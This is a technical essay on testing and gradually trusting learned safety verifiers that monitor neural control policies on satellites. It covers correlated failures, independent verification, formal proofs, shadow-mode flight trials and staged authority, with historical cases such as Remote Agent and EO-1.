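Simulated and hardware failures also tend to be weakly correlated when failures are rare, especially if the simulator omits some of their causes. Suppose the hardware fails in 1% of runs and the simulator in 0.1%, and every simulated failure also occurs on the hardware. The correlation is only about 0.3, so 20 paired runs give about the same precision as 22 hardware runs alone.

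Engineers could instead measure the stopping margin, which gives useful information in every run. But an average margin of 9.8 m does not show how often the margin falls below zero, which depends on rare worst cases. To estimate that, engineers would have to assume a shape for the distribution, and 20 runs can't confirm that shape far from the average.

Engineers can make better use of scarce hardware time by testing conditions in which failures are common enough to observe. If the verifier fails in 10% of simulated runs with a particular pair of faults, 20 hardware runs with the same faults have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure, provided the simulator is right. Engineers can then use any observed failures to correct the simulated failure rate in the paired estimate, although one or two failures still leave a wide margin of error. The result applies only to that pair of faults,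 so engineers still have to weight it by how often the pair occurs.

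## Having the verifier checked independently

Suppose a second team tests the inspector satellite's verifier in the same simulator that the developers used to train it. If the real thrusters are weaker than the simulated ones, the second team will label some hazardous burns safe, as the developers did, and count the verifier's acceptance of them as correct. Running ten times as many simulated flights would make the estimated miss rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

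### What each kind of independence can expose

A test can be independent of the developers in its people, data, simulator, failure definitions and reference judge.

| What is separate | Errors it can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | Coding slips, misread requirements, a flattering choice of tests | Errors in any tool that both teams use |
| Data | Sensor faults or terrain missing from the training data | Failures that occur in neither data set |
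| Simulator | A wrong mass, a missing eclipse, a missing delay | Mistakes that both teams take from the same documents |
| Failure definitions | A failure the developers did not list, such as an overheating battery | Wrong predictions about the failures on the list |
| Reference judge | Wrong labels, for example from rollouts that ended too early | Errors in cases that never reach the judge |

New data alone can help. The Perseverance drivers corrected Claude's route because they had images from the rover's own cameras. But a new simulator may be less independent than it looks. If both teams copy the thrust from the same incorrect data sheet, both simulators will mislabel the same burns. The second team should work from measurements wherever it can.

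### When the policy and the verifier share an error

Suppose the policy proposes a hazardous action in 1 decision out of 1,000, and the verifier misses 1% of hazardous actions. If the two errors are independent, the spacecraft executes a hazardous action in 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 decision out of 100,000. But if the verifier misses half of the hazardous actions that this policy actually proposes, the rate is 0.001 × 0.5 = 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. For the invented satellite, whose policy proposes 72 hazardous actions in 24 months, the expected number executed rises from 0.72 to 36.

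Multiplying the policy's error rate by the verifier's miss rate can give the wrong rate of undetected hazards, even if both rates are correct. Suppose glare blinds the camera in 2 situations out of 1,000, and the policy proposes a hazardous action in half of those situations and never in any other. Suppose also that the verifier would miss half of the hazards in glare and 0.9% of the hazards elsewhere. Averaged over all situations, the policy's error rate is 1 in 1,000 and the verifier's miss rate is 1%. A test that spreads its hazards evenly over all situations would measure that 1%, but in flight the verifier would miss half of the hazards, because they all occur in glare.

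In this example, the two programs are independent within each situation. In glare, each errs half the time, without regard to the other. Their errors coincide because the same situations are difficult for both. The general formula for the chance that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates in each situation. The covariance measures how much the two programs' failure rates rise and fall together across situations. In the glare example, the product is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00049, so nearly all the risk comes from the covariance.

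Engineers rarely know the covariance. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Confirming even a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent decisions without a joint failure. That would test the whole system directly, so nobody would need to multiply the two rates.

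### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently of one another. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes 27 programs that students wrote from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

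The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

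Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One of the Virginia programs failed 71 times, and the same two California programs failed each time it did. Those two failed only 427 and 1,368 times overall, so by chance neither would be expected to fail on even one of the same tests as the Virginia program. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so the three may have given different wrong answers, but if they gave the same one, a majority vote among them would have accepted it.

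Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited numerical precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Two teams of spacecraft engineers could likewise both assume that a reaction wheel responds instantly.

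The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their courses. Knight and Leveson write that the result may not extend to other programs and does not show that using several versions is useless. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that separately written versions do improve reliability on average, and that Airbus flight controls have used such software for years with apparently no critical failure where it was used. A second simulator is therefore worth having, but engineers can't multiply the two simulators' error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

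### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby look for an arrangement in which probabilities can validly be multiplied. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. One channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the plant's assessors required it to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

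Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the chance that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
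4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one demand therefore does not change the chance that B is imperfect.

The chance of a system failure on one demand is then at most p_A × p_B. This bound has no covariance term because the fourth step compares a failure on one occasion with a permanent property of the design.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into a separate probability C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if one exists. The bound becomes

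C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates in the absence of a shared cause. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so even a B that was certainly perfect would only halve the risk. Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience in estimating the probability of imperfection, although they consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

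A policy with a verifier is closer to what they call a monitored architecture, in which one channel does the work and a simpler one raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

M_1 + F_A × P_B1

- F_A is the rate at which the working channel fails.
- P_B1 is the chance that the monitor is imperfect at catching such failures.
- M_1 is the rate of failures due to anything the two share, such as a sensor.

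Suppose the invented satellite's monitor is a fixed rule with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Leaving M_1 aside, the chance that any of the 72 hazardous actions gets through is at most 1 in 1,000, because a perfect rule stops all of them. This meets the satellite's 1% limit no matter how many hazardous actions the policy produces. But if a shared position sensor lets through one hazardous action every 100 months on average, the chance of at least one in 24 months is about 21%.

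A learned verifier can't replace the monitor in this argument. A single miss in testing proves it imperfect, so P_B1 is 1 and including the verifier doesn't improve the formula's result. Even if testing finds no misses, a claim of perfection would require a design simple enough to analyse completely. The benefit of a learned verifier therefore has to be shown by measurement, though a fixed rule used alongside it could support the stronger argument.

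The fixed rule also has to describe the right thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40° per second as a sign of faulty data. But the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its requirements specified. They exclude the link between a monitored quantity and the real event from the claim of perfection, because that link can be good in one situation and poor in another.

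### What a formal proof covers

The claim that a channel may be perfect usually rests on formal methods, which use mathematics to show that a program or model satisfies a stated property. *Model checking* does this by having a computer examine every state the model can reach.

Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, designed a verifier for sequences of telecommands, the low-level instructions that operate a satellite. Ground teams normally check these sequences before upload, but Mussot and colleagues wanted the satellite to change its own plan and a small onboard program to accept or reject the result. The safety argument then does not depend on the planner, so the planner can be as complicated as its designers like.

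They described each device as a machine with a few states and rules for moving between them. The radio modulator, for instance, can switch on only if the amplifier is already on, and the satellite must not start imaging while it points at the Sun. The verifier steps through a proposed sequence in this model and rejects it if any rule fails. Different evidence supports each step from the requirements to the running program:

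| Step | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|
| From written requirements to the model | People compare the two, which took a day |
| From the model to Lustre, a language for control software | An automatic translator does the work, and an expert reads the output |
| From Lustre to C code | A verified or certified compiler |
| From accepted sequences to safe operation | Proposed tests on a reference simulator |

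The verifier is meant to be *sound*, meaning that every sequence it accepts is safe. A sound verifier would have a miss rate of zero, but only for hazards in the model. The model leaves out the geometry of image-taking and gives every operation an exact duration. In one example, the modulator needs two control cycles to switch on. If an ageing modulator needed three, the verifier could accept a transmission that starts too early. InnoCube's reaction wheels would not fit such a model because they have random delays of up to 20 seconds.

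In *Glass Box at Orbit*, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) apply formal methods to the actions of an onboard neural network. Their verifier checks each action against six rules on power, temperature, battery charge, collision risk, radiation and the network's confidence. They also define seven properties that must hold over time, for example that the satellite stays in safe mode until its recovery is confirmed. They report checking these properties against the rules with two standard tools, Z3 and NuSMV.

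Such a check can show that the rules are consistent with the properties, but not that the rules suit the satellite or that their inputs are accurate. Glass Box reads its inputs from a simulated digital twin, and Barma and colleagues have tested it only in simulation. If the twin reports a battery charge of 31% when the real charge is 15%, the rule that requires more than 20% will still pass. AMPLE-GNC's model-checked shield also depends on the state it receives.

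The paper's example contains an error that model checking did not catch. Three minutes before an eclipse, the network proposes to search images for wildfires. The satellite generates 4.20 W, and the task would raise consumption to 4.22 W. The power rule requires a surplus of 0.5 W, so the verifier flags the action and postpones it by six minutes, to what the paper calls the sunlit period after the eclipse. But the satellite would then be only three minutes into the eclipse, which typically lasts about half an hour. Its solar panels would produce nothing, and the shortfall would be 4.22 W instead of 0.02 W.

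The power rule, as the example applies it, rejects every action in darkness, because the panels never produce a surplus then. The temperature rule checks only the present temperature, so it would pass an action that was about to overheat the battery. The logic is consistent, but an outsider with a separate power simulation would probably notice these problems quickly.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

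A proof also covers only the code that someone checked. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent, an AI system that planned and carried out activities, took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Less than a day later it stopped executing commands. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the cause, a deadlock in which two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

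One of them checked for new signals, found none and went on to wait. A signal arrived in the brief gap between these two steps, so the program missed it. Engineers can prevent this by making the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Havelund's group had found the same error pattern in 1997 in another part of the program. They had translated about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and model checking revealed five errors, including this one. The modelling took 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. But the group was evaluating the method and had no resources to check the rest of the program. After that check had ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight.

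Ordinary testing had not found the deadlock either. It never appeared in over 300 hours of system-level tests, and Muscettola, a member of the Remote Agent team, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Those runs would put the failure rate below about 0.1% per run if flight conditions matched the tests, but the deadlock depended on precise timing that the tests had not reproduced.

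After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error without help from the engineers who had already diagnosed it. Some members read the code over a weekend and passed about 700 suspicious lines to colleagues, without saying where they thought the error was. The colleagues built a model, and the model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. The exercise was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Recognising it made the search faster, which suggests that engineers who find an error should look for the same pattern everywhere else, including in code written later.

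### A blind trial of the verifier

The same idea can be extended to a learned verifier, with more separation between the teams:

1. The developers freeze the verifier, the policy and the backup. Any later change starts a new trial.
2. Outsiders receive the hardware measurements and design documents, but not the developers' simulator or list of failures. They build a second simulator, write their own list and prepare secret fault cases.
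3. Both teams agree on the pass limits and the number of attempts before anyone runs a case.
4. An organiser from neither team plants known simulator errors, to find out whether the trial can detect them.
5. The outsiders run the cases. When the simulators disagree, hardware data or basic physics decides.
6. The outsiders retire every case whose details the developers have seen.

The organiser can plant errors by making altered copies of the training simulator. One copy might make the thrusters 20% too strong, another might leave out eclipses, and a third might leave out delays in the reaction wheels. The developers' training procedure then produces a verifier from each copy, and the outsiders test these alongside the real one without knowing which is which. If the verifier trained without eclipses passes, the trial can't detect that kind of error, so a pass by the real verifier is no evidence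 that its simulator models eclipses correctly.

If the trial rejects all of 20 verifiers with planted errors, we can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of similar errors. This figure applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. The organiser can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and may make them larger and easier to detect than the errors developers overlook. The planted errors should therefore include small ones near the decision threshold.

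Each extra attempt gives a poor verifier another chance to pass by luck. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a verifier tested once must catch all of 299 independent hazards. If the developers may try three times, each attempt should carry only a third of the 5% risk of passing a poor verifier. That takes 408 fresh hazards per attempt, or 1,224 in all, for each type of failure.

Cases where the simulators agree also need checking. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, because such a test can't detect a shared fault. If the outsiders run 10,000 cases and the simulators disagree in 200, the judge should examine all 200 and a random sample of the other 9,800. If the agreed labels in a sample of 300 are all correct, probably fewer than 1% of the 9,800 are wrong, but that could still be as many as 98 cases.

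Measurement or calculation is a better way to settle the 200 disagreements than a majority vote among simulators, because two of the simulators may share the error. If the simulators disagree about how fast the inspector can brake, engineers can measure the thrusters. For other disagreements, arithmetic is enough. A satellite that draws 15 W through 30 minutes of darkness must lose about 27 kJ from its battery, so a simulator that shows a smaller loss is wrong. If neither method settles a case, the outsiders should report it as unresolved and not count it as a pass.

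After a failed case is retired, the developers still need its details to correct the verifier, and they can keep it to check that the old error has not returned. But it can't count in a later acceptance trial, because a retrained network may have memorised the answer.

The main objection is the cost of a second simulator. The outsiders can reduce it by rebuilding only the parts that determine whether an action is hazardous, such as braking, battery charge and the angle to the Sun. Language models may also help. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one program now that language models write them cheaply. But if the same language model helps to write both simulators, it may well introduce the same mistake into both.

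### What NASA and ECSS require

NASA has a formal programme of independent verification and validation, or IV&V, at a dedicated facility. NASA's *SWE-141*, the relevant requirement in its software rules, makes IV&V compulsory for three groups of projects:

- Category 1 projects, which include human spaceflight, projects that cost over $1 billion and those with significant radioactive material;
- Category 2 projects, generally those between $250 million and $1 billion or of high priority, if their payload is in one of the two classes with the lowest tolerance for risk;
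- any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects.

The current edition of the rules took effect in March 2022 and expires in March 2027, according to NASA (2022). A project can ask for an exception, but NASA's *SWE-223* gives the final decision to the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance.

The reviewers can't have worked on the software, and they must report to different managers and have a budget the developers don't control. This independence leaves them free to criticise, which matters when a launch date is close. They examine how the software behaves in normal operation and during faults. But a team could meet all these conditions and still test a learned verifier in the developers' simulator, with the developers' list of failures. The project's IV&V plan would have to specify a separate simulator and a separate list. NASA's credibility ratings for simulators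 would help to identify weak points in a shared simulator, but wouldn't make it independent.

Many early learned verifiers will probably fly on small, cheap satellites, which need IV&V only if a mission directorate selects them for it. Remote Agent, a flight experiment, is a precedent. Havelund and colleagues write that it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) sets common standards for European space projects. The first issue of its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives non-binding guidance. According to the handbook, engineers can't verify machine learning for critical uses under the ordinary software standards, because those standards assume deterministic programs.

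The handbook sorts software into four criticality categories, from A to D, and its guidance does not cover category A. Thales Alenia Space (2025) explains that the category also determines how rigorous the independent validation must be. Software is in category A if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing compensates for it. Software that compensates for such a failure is also in category A.

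If a neural policy could cause a catastrophic failure, adding a qualifying software verifier moves the policy from category A to category B, where the handbook applies. But the verifier itself is then in category A, so the handbook doesn't cover a learned verifier. If the worst outcome is one step less severe, such as the loss of the mission, the verifier is in category B and the handbook covers it.

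Even then, the handbook recommends against using one machine-learning component to compensate for another, because both could fail from the same cause. A learned verifier that guards a neural policy is used this way. In an example about a lunar lander, however, the handbook mentions a second learned algorithm as a possible cross-check on altitude, but suggests that a conventional one may be preferable.

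As an alternative, it describes a *safety cage*, a set of rules that blocks the learned component's output before it can lead to a catastrophic state. In the lander example, a conventional estimate runs beside the learned one, and another check compares new data with the training data. A project could follow this advice by relying on fixed rules for the compensation and adding a learned verifier as an extra layer. The project would then get no credit for the learned verifier in the criticality assessment, even though the verifier might be the only protection against hazards that no rule describes.

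The European Space Agency (ESA) has since run a project meant as a step towards extending the handbook. The project's three test cases are detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. All three involve software interpreting data, and none includes a learned component that can block a spacecraft's actions.

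## Testing in flight and deciding how much authority to give

Even independent ground testing misses effects nobody anticipated, such as a random delay in a reaction wheel. A real flight includes these effects, but it produces few hazards, and a mistake can end the mission. Engineers can therefore start with *shadow mode*, in which the verifier evaluates proposed actions in flight but cannot block them.

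### What shadow mode can measure

Each decision goes through five steps:

1. The flight software gives the verifier a copy of the state estimate and the proposed action.
2. The verifier computes a danger score and a verdict, and stores them with its inputs, the time and the software version.
3. The flight software ignores the verdict and passes the action to the spacecraft's other safeguards as usual.
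4. If those safeguards allow the action, the spacecraft carries it out and its sensors record the result.
5. Engineers download the record, and the reference judge decides whether the action was hazardous.

The stored times show whether the slowest verdicts would have arrived early enough. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) found that most of the runtime assurance algorithms it tested took well under a second on space processors. But in flight, other programs compete for the same processor. In February 2005, a spike in processor load on NASA's Earth-observing satellite EO-1 kept an onboard program from registering that an instrument's cover had closed, so the program sent the command again. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) explains that the program had a lower priority than any of the flight software's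 own tasks.

Shadow mode also reveals false refusals, because the refused actions still go ahead. If no failure follows, the refusal was probably wrong, but it may have been right if the policy escaped with a manoeuvre the backup can't perform, such as a sideways burn when the backup can only brake. The judge should therefore simulate the backup from the recorded state.

The same record shows how often flight inputs differ from training inputs, and how often the verifier disagrees with the fixed rules or a second simulator. Engineers should examine each disagreement.

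Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) warn in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that a verifier in shadow mode could still interfere with critical processes or corrupt data, though they think good software engineering can usually deal with this. The mission in *Learning in Orbit* took several such precautions. It ran its experiments in containers with limited access to files, its flight computer usually kept the experimental payload on for less than an hour, and it reserved two processor cores for the service that executes commands.

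Shadow mode can't show that an intervention would have worked. When the inspector is already closing at 0.95 m/s and has about five seconds to start braking, the verifier records a refusal but doesn't trigger the braking burn, so engineers don't learn whether the burn would have started in time. Refusals after the first are also misleading, because a verifier with authority would have ended the approach at the first one. If the verifier flags 30 proposals during one approach, engineers should count one refusal.

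While the verifier runs in shadow mode, another safeguard has to stop hazardous actions, because shadow mode doesn't protect the spacecraft from the policy's mistakes, only from the verifier's. Fixed rules may not be enough. The invented satellite's rules let through seven hazardous actions in 24 months, and at that rate nearly two would go ahead in six months of shadow mode. Engineers can keep the satellite farther from its target during this period, so that there is time to recover from a bad burn. They can also let conventional software fly the spacecraft while the policy and the verifier both run in shadow mode, as AstroForge planned for its Solo system. This is safer, but the policy then proposes actions only from states that the conventional software reached.

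### Eighteen hazards in six months

The invented satellite's policy proposes 3,000 actions a month, of which about three are hazardous. Six months of shadow mode would produce the following evidence:

| Decisions | Number | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Safe proposals | 17,982 | A false-refusal rate of 2%, to within about 0.2 percentage points |
| Hazardous proposals | 18 | A miss rate below about 15%, if the verifier flags all of them |
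| Hazardous proposals that fixed rules do not stop | about 2 | A miss rate below about 78%, if the verifier flags both |

After 18 hazards with no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the verifier's miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 15%. The satellite needs a miss rate of no more than 0.014%. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 21,500 hazards with no misses, or about 600 years at three hazards a month. A hundred identical satellites would still need six years, and any error in the verifier would affect all of them.

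Flight data can refute the claim much faster than they can support it. If the miss rate were 0.014%, the chance of at least one miss among 18 hazards would be about 1 in 400. One confirmed miss in the first six months would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is wrong.

The judge has to examine accepted actions as well as refused ones to find a miss. Engineers can simulate every proposal when there are about 100 a day.

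### The AFRL flight

On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced a flight with safety systems in shadow mode. According to AFRL (2026), a neural network uplinked to a CubeSat controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. Watchdogs checked for situations engineers had not verified, and guardrails, AFRL's term for runtime assurance, compared the satellite's state and the network's outputs with safety limits. Both recorded how they would have responded.

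This is probably the flight that Hobbs and colleagues describe in their 2026 testing framework. Both accounts include a CubeSat, a network trained by reinforcement learning, a watchdog and guardrails. The paper also carries an AFRL release number. But neither account refers to the other, so the match is an inference. If the match is correct, the network avoided the Sun without help from the guardrails.

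The watchdog in the paper, BetterNet, is a statistical model that takes as input the intermediate values inside the policy's neural network. Engineers fitted it to simulated flights to estimate the chance that the policy would meet two requirements, which were pointing the satellite within 30° of an assigned direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

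In this one event, the satellite missed its pointing target because it was turning to avoid the Sun. This was a performance shortfall, not a safety failure, since the satellite stayed outside the 45° limit. A verifier that refused the turn because of BetterNet's warning would have made the satellite less safe.

A geometric calculation might have given the same warning. The satellite can meet both requirements only while the Sun is at least 15° from the assigned direction, and engineers can calculate the Sun's path in advance. A comparison with that calculation would show how much BetterNet adds. Engineers would also need many uneventful flights to measure its false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues do not say whether BetterNet ran aboard the satellite or processed the data afterwards, so the result is no evidence of its speed on a flight processor.

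The magazine Aerospace America reported that in an earlier demonstration, BetterNet caught nine out of ten bad position and orientation estimates from a small satellite's camera system. Missing one in ten may be acceptable for a warning system, but not for the only protection against a collision.

The guardrails are closer to an action verifier because they check the network's outputs before the satellite acts on them. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results for a later publication, which had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

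### How the EO-1 team handed over control

EO-1 provides an older example of giving software authority in steps. Its onboard agent analysed images and chose new targets, for instance when it detected a volcanic eruption. It used hand-built models of the satellite, with no learned verifier. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe several layers of protection against each hazard. To keep the instruments from facing the Sun with their covers open, for example:

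- ground staff checked the satellite's orientation for periods when the covers were open;
- the planner scheduled turns only when the covers were closed;
- the program that carried out the plan blocked turns if a cover was open;
- the flight software put the satellite into safe mode if an open instrument pointed near the Sun.

All the agent's commands also passed through one piece of software, where operators could cut them off.

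These layers were not fully independent. The team generated some of the second program's checks automatically from the planner's model, so an error in the model would have appeared in both. The paper's example may contain such an error. The text and code comments say that an instrument's cover must be open for a calibration, but the planner's code and the generated check both require it to be closed. The comments may be wrong instead, but comparing the two programs could not have shown which was correct.

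For the ground tests, the team built a separate safety monitor without using the agent's models. It checked the actual commands for violations, though it used the same list of constraints as the agent. Before a new software version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on ordinary computers, a month on computers running the flight operating system, and a week on the flight testbeds. If failures occur at a constant rate, a week without one shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three a week. The longer runs gave tighter limits but could not reproduce the flight computer's timing.

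The team then gave the agent more to do in stages:

| Date | First use in flight |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Detecting clouds in images |
| May 2003 | Sending commands from the agent to the flight software |
| July 2003 | Carrying out plans that the planner had made on the ground |
| October 2003 | Commanding a calibration image and its transmission |
| January 2004 | Making a science observation by itself |
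| April 2004 | Analysing an image and choosing a follow-up observation |

Flight still exposed errors that the ground tests had missed. In July 2004 the agent refused to start a scheduled transmission because the transceiver's voltage and current were outside their limits. Those limits were valid only when the transceiver was already on. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always supplied the "on" values, so the rule that checked them had passed every test.

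Operators started the transmission by hand. The agent also refused to erase the stored images because the transmission had not succeeded, so its refusal to transmit did little harm. If the rule had first run in shadow mode while operators commanded the transmissions, it would probably have recorded a false refusal at the first contact. Tran and colleagues write that modelling errors like this one were the most common type of anomaly. None of the four anomalies they describe in detail was a missed hazard. The mission lost some image processing and a planned contact, one transmission was delayed, and one command had to be repeated.

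### Outcomes that refusals hide

Once refusals take effect, engineers lose some of the evidence they had in shadow mode. In a typical month, the hypothetical satellite's verifier refuses about three hazardous actions and 60 safe ones. None of the 63 is carried out, so the record contains 63 refusals and no accidents, just as it would if all 63 actions had been safe.

The missing outcomes can also damage the next version of the verifier. If engineers label every refused action hazardous and train on those labels, the new verifier learns to repeat the old one's false refusals. If they leave the refused actions out, the training data lack many of the cases closest to the threshold.

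*Replay* recovers some of these outcomes by simulating the refused action and the backup from the recorded state. The result depends on the simulator, so it should also be checked in the independent team's simulator. The EO-1 team had stronger evidence for its replays because it fed the agent recorded telemetry of how the satellite had responded to commands. No such telemetry exists for a refused action, because the satellite never carried it out.

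Hardware tests can replace parts of the simulation with measurements. Engineers might try a refused turn on an air bearing, or send the commands for a refused burn to a thruster on a test stand. They can do this for only a few cases, so they should include some with scores near the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

A *reversible trial* tests the intervention itself, using an artificial limit that the spacecraft can cross without harm. In their 2022 paper on readiness levels, Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two spacecraft that fly 50 km apart while their software acts as if they were 1 km apart.

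In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a modified F-16 fighter. Their safety filter, which was not learned, gradually mixed a backup turn into the pilot's commands as the aircraft approached a limit. In one test, they told the pilot to try to fly through an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them. The team reports success on all 14 test points, which puts the failure rate below about 19% if the tests were independent. In a separate test of acceleration limits, the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands with a delay. The team counted this as a success, so testers should specify the allowed overshoot before a trial.

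For the inspector, engineers could place an imaginary keep-out zone in empty space. They could then let a random half of the burns that the verifier refused go ahead, each followed by the braking backup. A refusal would count as correct if the inspector then entered the zone, and as false if it stayed out. The other refusals would take effect at once, to test the handover to the backup.

Fuel limits the number of such trials. Approaching at 1 m/s and braking to a stop uses about 2 m/s of delta-v, so the 299 hazards needed to support a 1% miss rate would use about 600 m/s. Even the agent with high fuel use in Pilone and Bucchioni's study needed only 22 to 33 m/s. Trials of pointing limits use far less fuel because reaction wheels run on electricity. With an imaginary Sun and one turn per orbit, a satellite could complete 299 trials in about 19 days.

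An imaginary target doesn't produce reflections, glare or loose insulation, so these trials can't test how the real sensors respond to a real target. The hazards also come from the test plan, so the result may not apply to those the policy would propose.

### Four stages of authority

Lu and colleagues define a policy's control authority as the commands or mission decisions it can change. A verifier's authority can similarly mean the set of actions it can stop. Engineers could extend it in four stages:

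| Authority | Evidence needed first | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Advising ground staff | Successful ground trials, and proof that the verifier cannot disturb other software | Warnings arrive too late to use, or the verifier overloads the processor |
| Refusing reversible actions | Months of shadow mode with an explanation for every refusal | False refusals exceed their limit, or the verifier blocks a command needed for recovery |
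| Refusing with an automatic backup | Reversible trials of the whole handover, and enough tests of the backup | The backup fails, a verdict arrives late, or another safeguard catches a miss |
| Acting as sole protection | Enough hazards without a miss to support the safety claim, in an independent simulator that agrees with hardware data | One miss, or conditions outside the tested range |

In the first stage, people still make every decision, so the verifier can help only with actions they plan in advance. It might warn them about photographs scheduled for tomorrow, but not about a burn due in ten seconds.

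In the second, the verifier can postpone actions the spacecraft can safely take later, such as taking a photograph or sending stored data. Ground staff need a way to override it, because repeatedly postponing transmissions could leave them without information about the spacecraft.

The third stage adds the risk that the backup fails. The hypothetical satellite needs about 450,000 backup tests, and most would have to be run in simulation. Fixed rules stay active and can catch some of what the verifier misses.

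In the fourth stage, the verifier is the only thing that stops the hazard. For the invented satellite, these hazards are the seven hazardous actions that get past the fixed rules. To show that it meets the required miss rate of about 0.14%, the verifier would have to catch about 2,100 such hazards without a miss, far more than would occur in flight.

The stage can differ between hazards. A verifier might have authority to turn a camera away from the Sun but only give advice about collisions. Engineers also have to decide what happens when they withdraw the verifier's authority. In the second and third stages, the verifier can go back to giving advice if other safeguards protect the spacecraft well enough. In the fourth, switching the verifier off would leave the spacecraft unprotected, so the policy has to lose its authority too. The inspector, for example, could retreat to an ellipse where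 it can stay without using fuel.

It is better to set the limits before the flight than after the first mistake. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that one error would probably lead pilots to switch an automatic system off. They also warn of the opposite problem, where people rely on automation in unsuitable situations. If the invented satellite's 60 or so false refusals a month are independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 83. A higher count should therefore start an investigation, and a confirmed miss should lead to immediate withdrawal.

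Before giving a verifier more authority, engineers should count the hazards it has faced as well as its months in orbit. The highest readiness level in the 2022 paper requires successful operations in several programmes, but a verifier could complete those missions without facing a hazard, just as InnoCube's monitor never had to intervene.

### Retesting after a change

A change in the policy, verifier, spacecraft or mission phase can invalidate part of the evidence for each stage:

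| Change | What may be wrong afterwards | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | The miss rate, because the policy proposes different hazards | Threshold calibration and the four-arm trial |
| New verifier or flight software | Verdicts near the threshold, and their timing | Replay of recorded decisions, processor tests and closed-loop tests; a new verifier also needs a new acceptance trial |
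| Hardware wear | The boundary between safe and hazardous actions | Measurements of thrusters, wheels and sensors, then simulations with the new values |
| New mission phase | The list of failures and the range of conditions | Hazard analysis, fault combinations and shadow mode |

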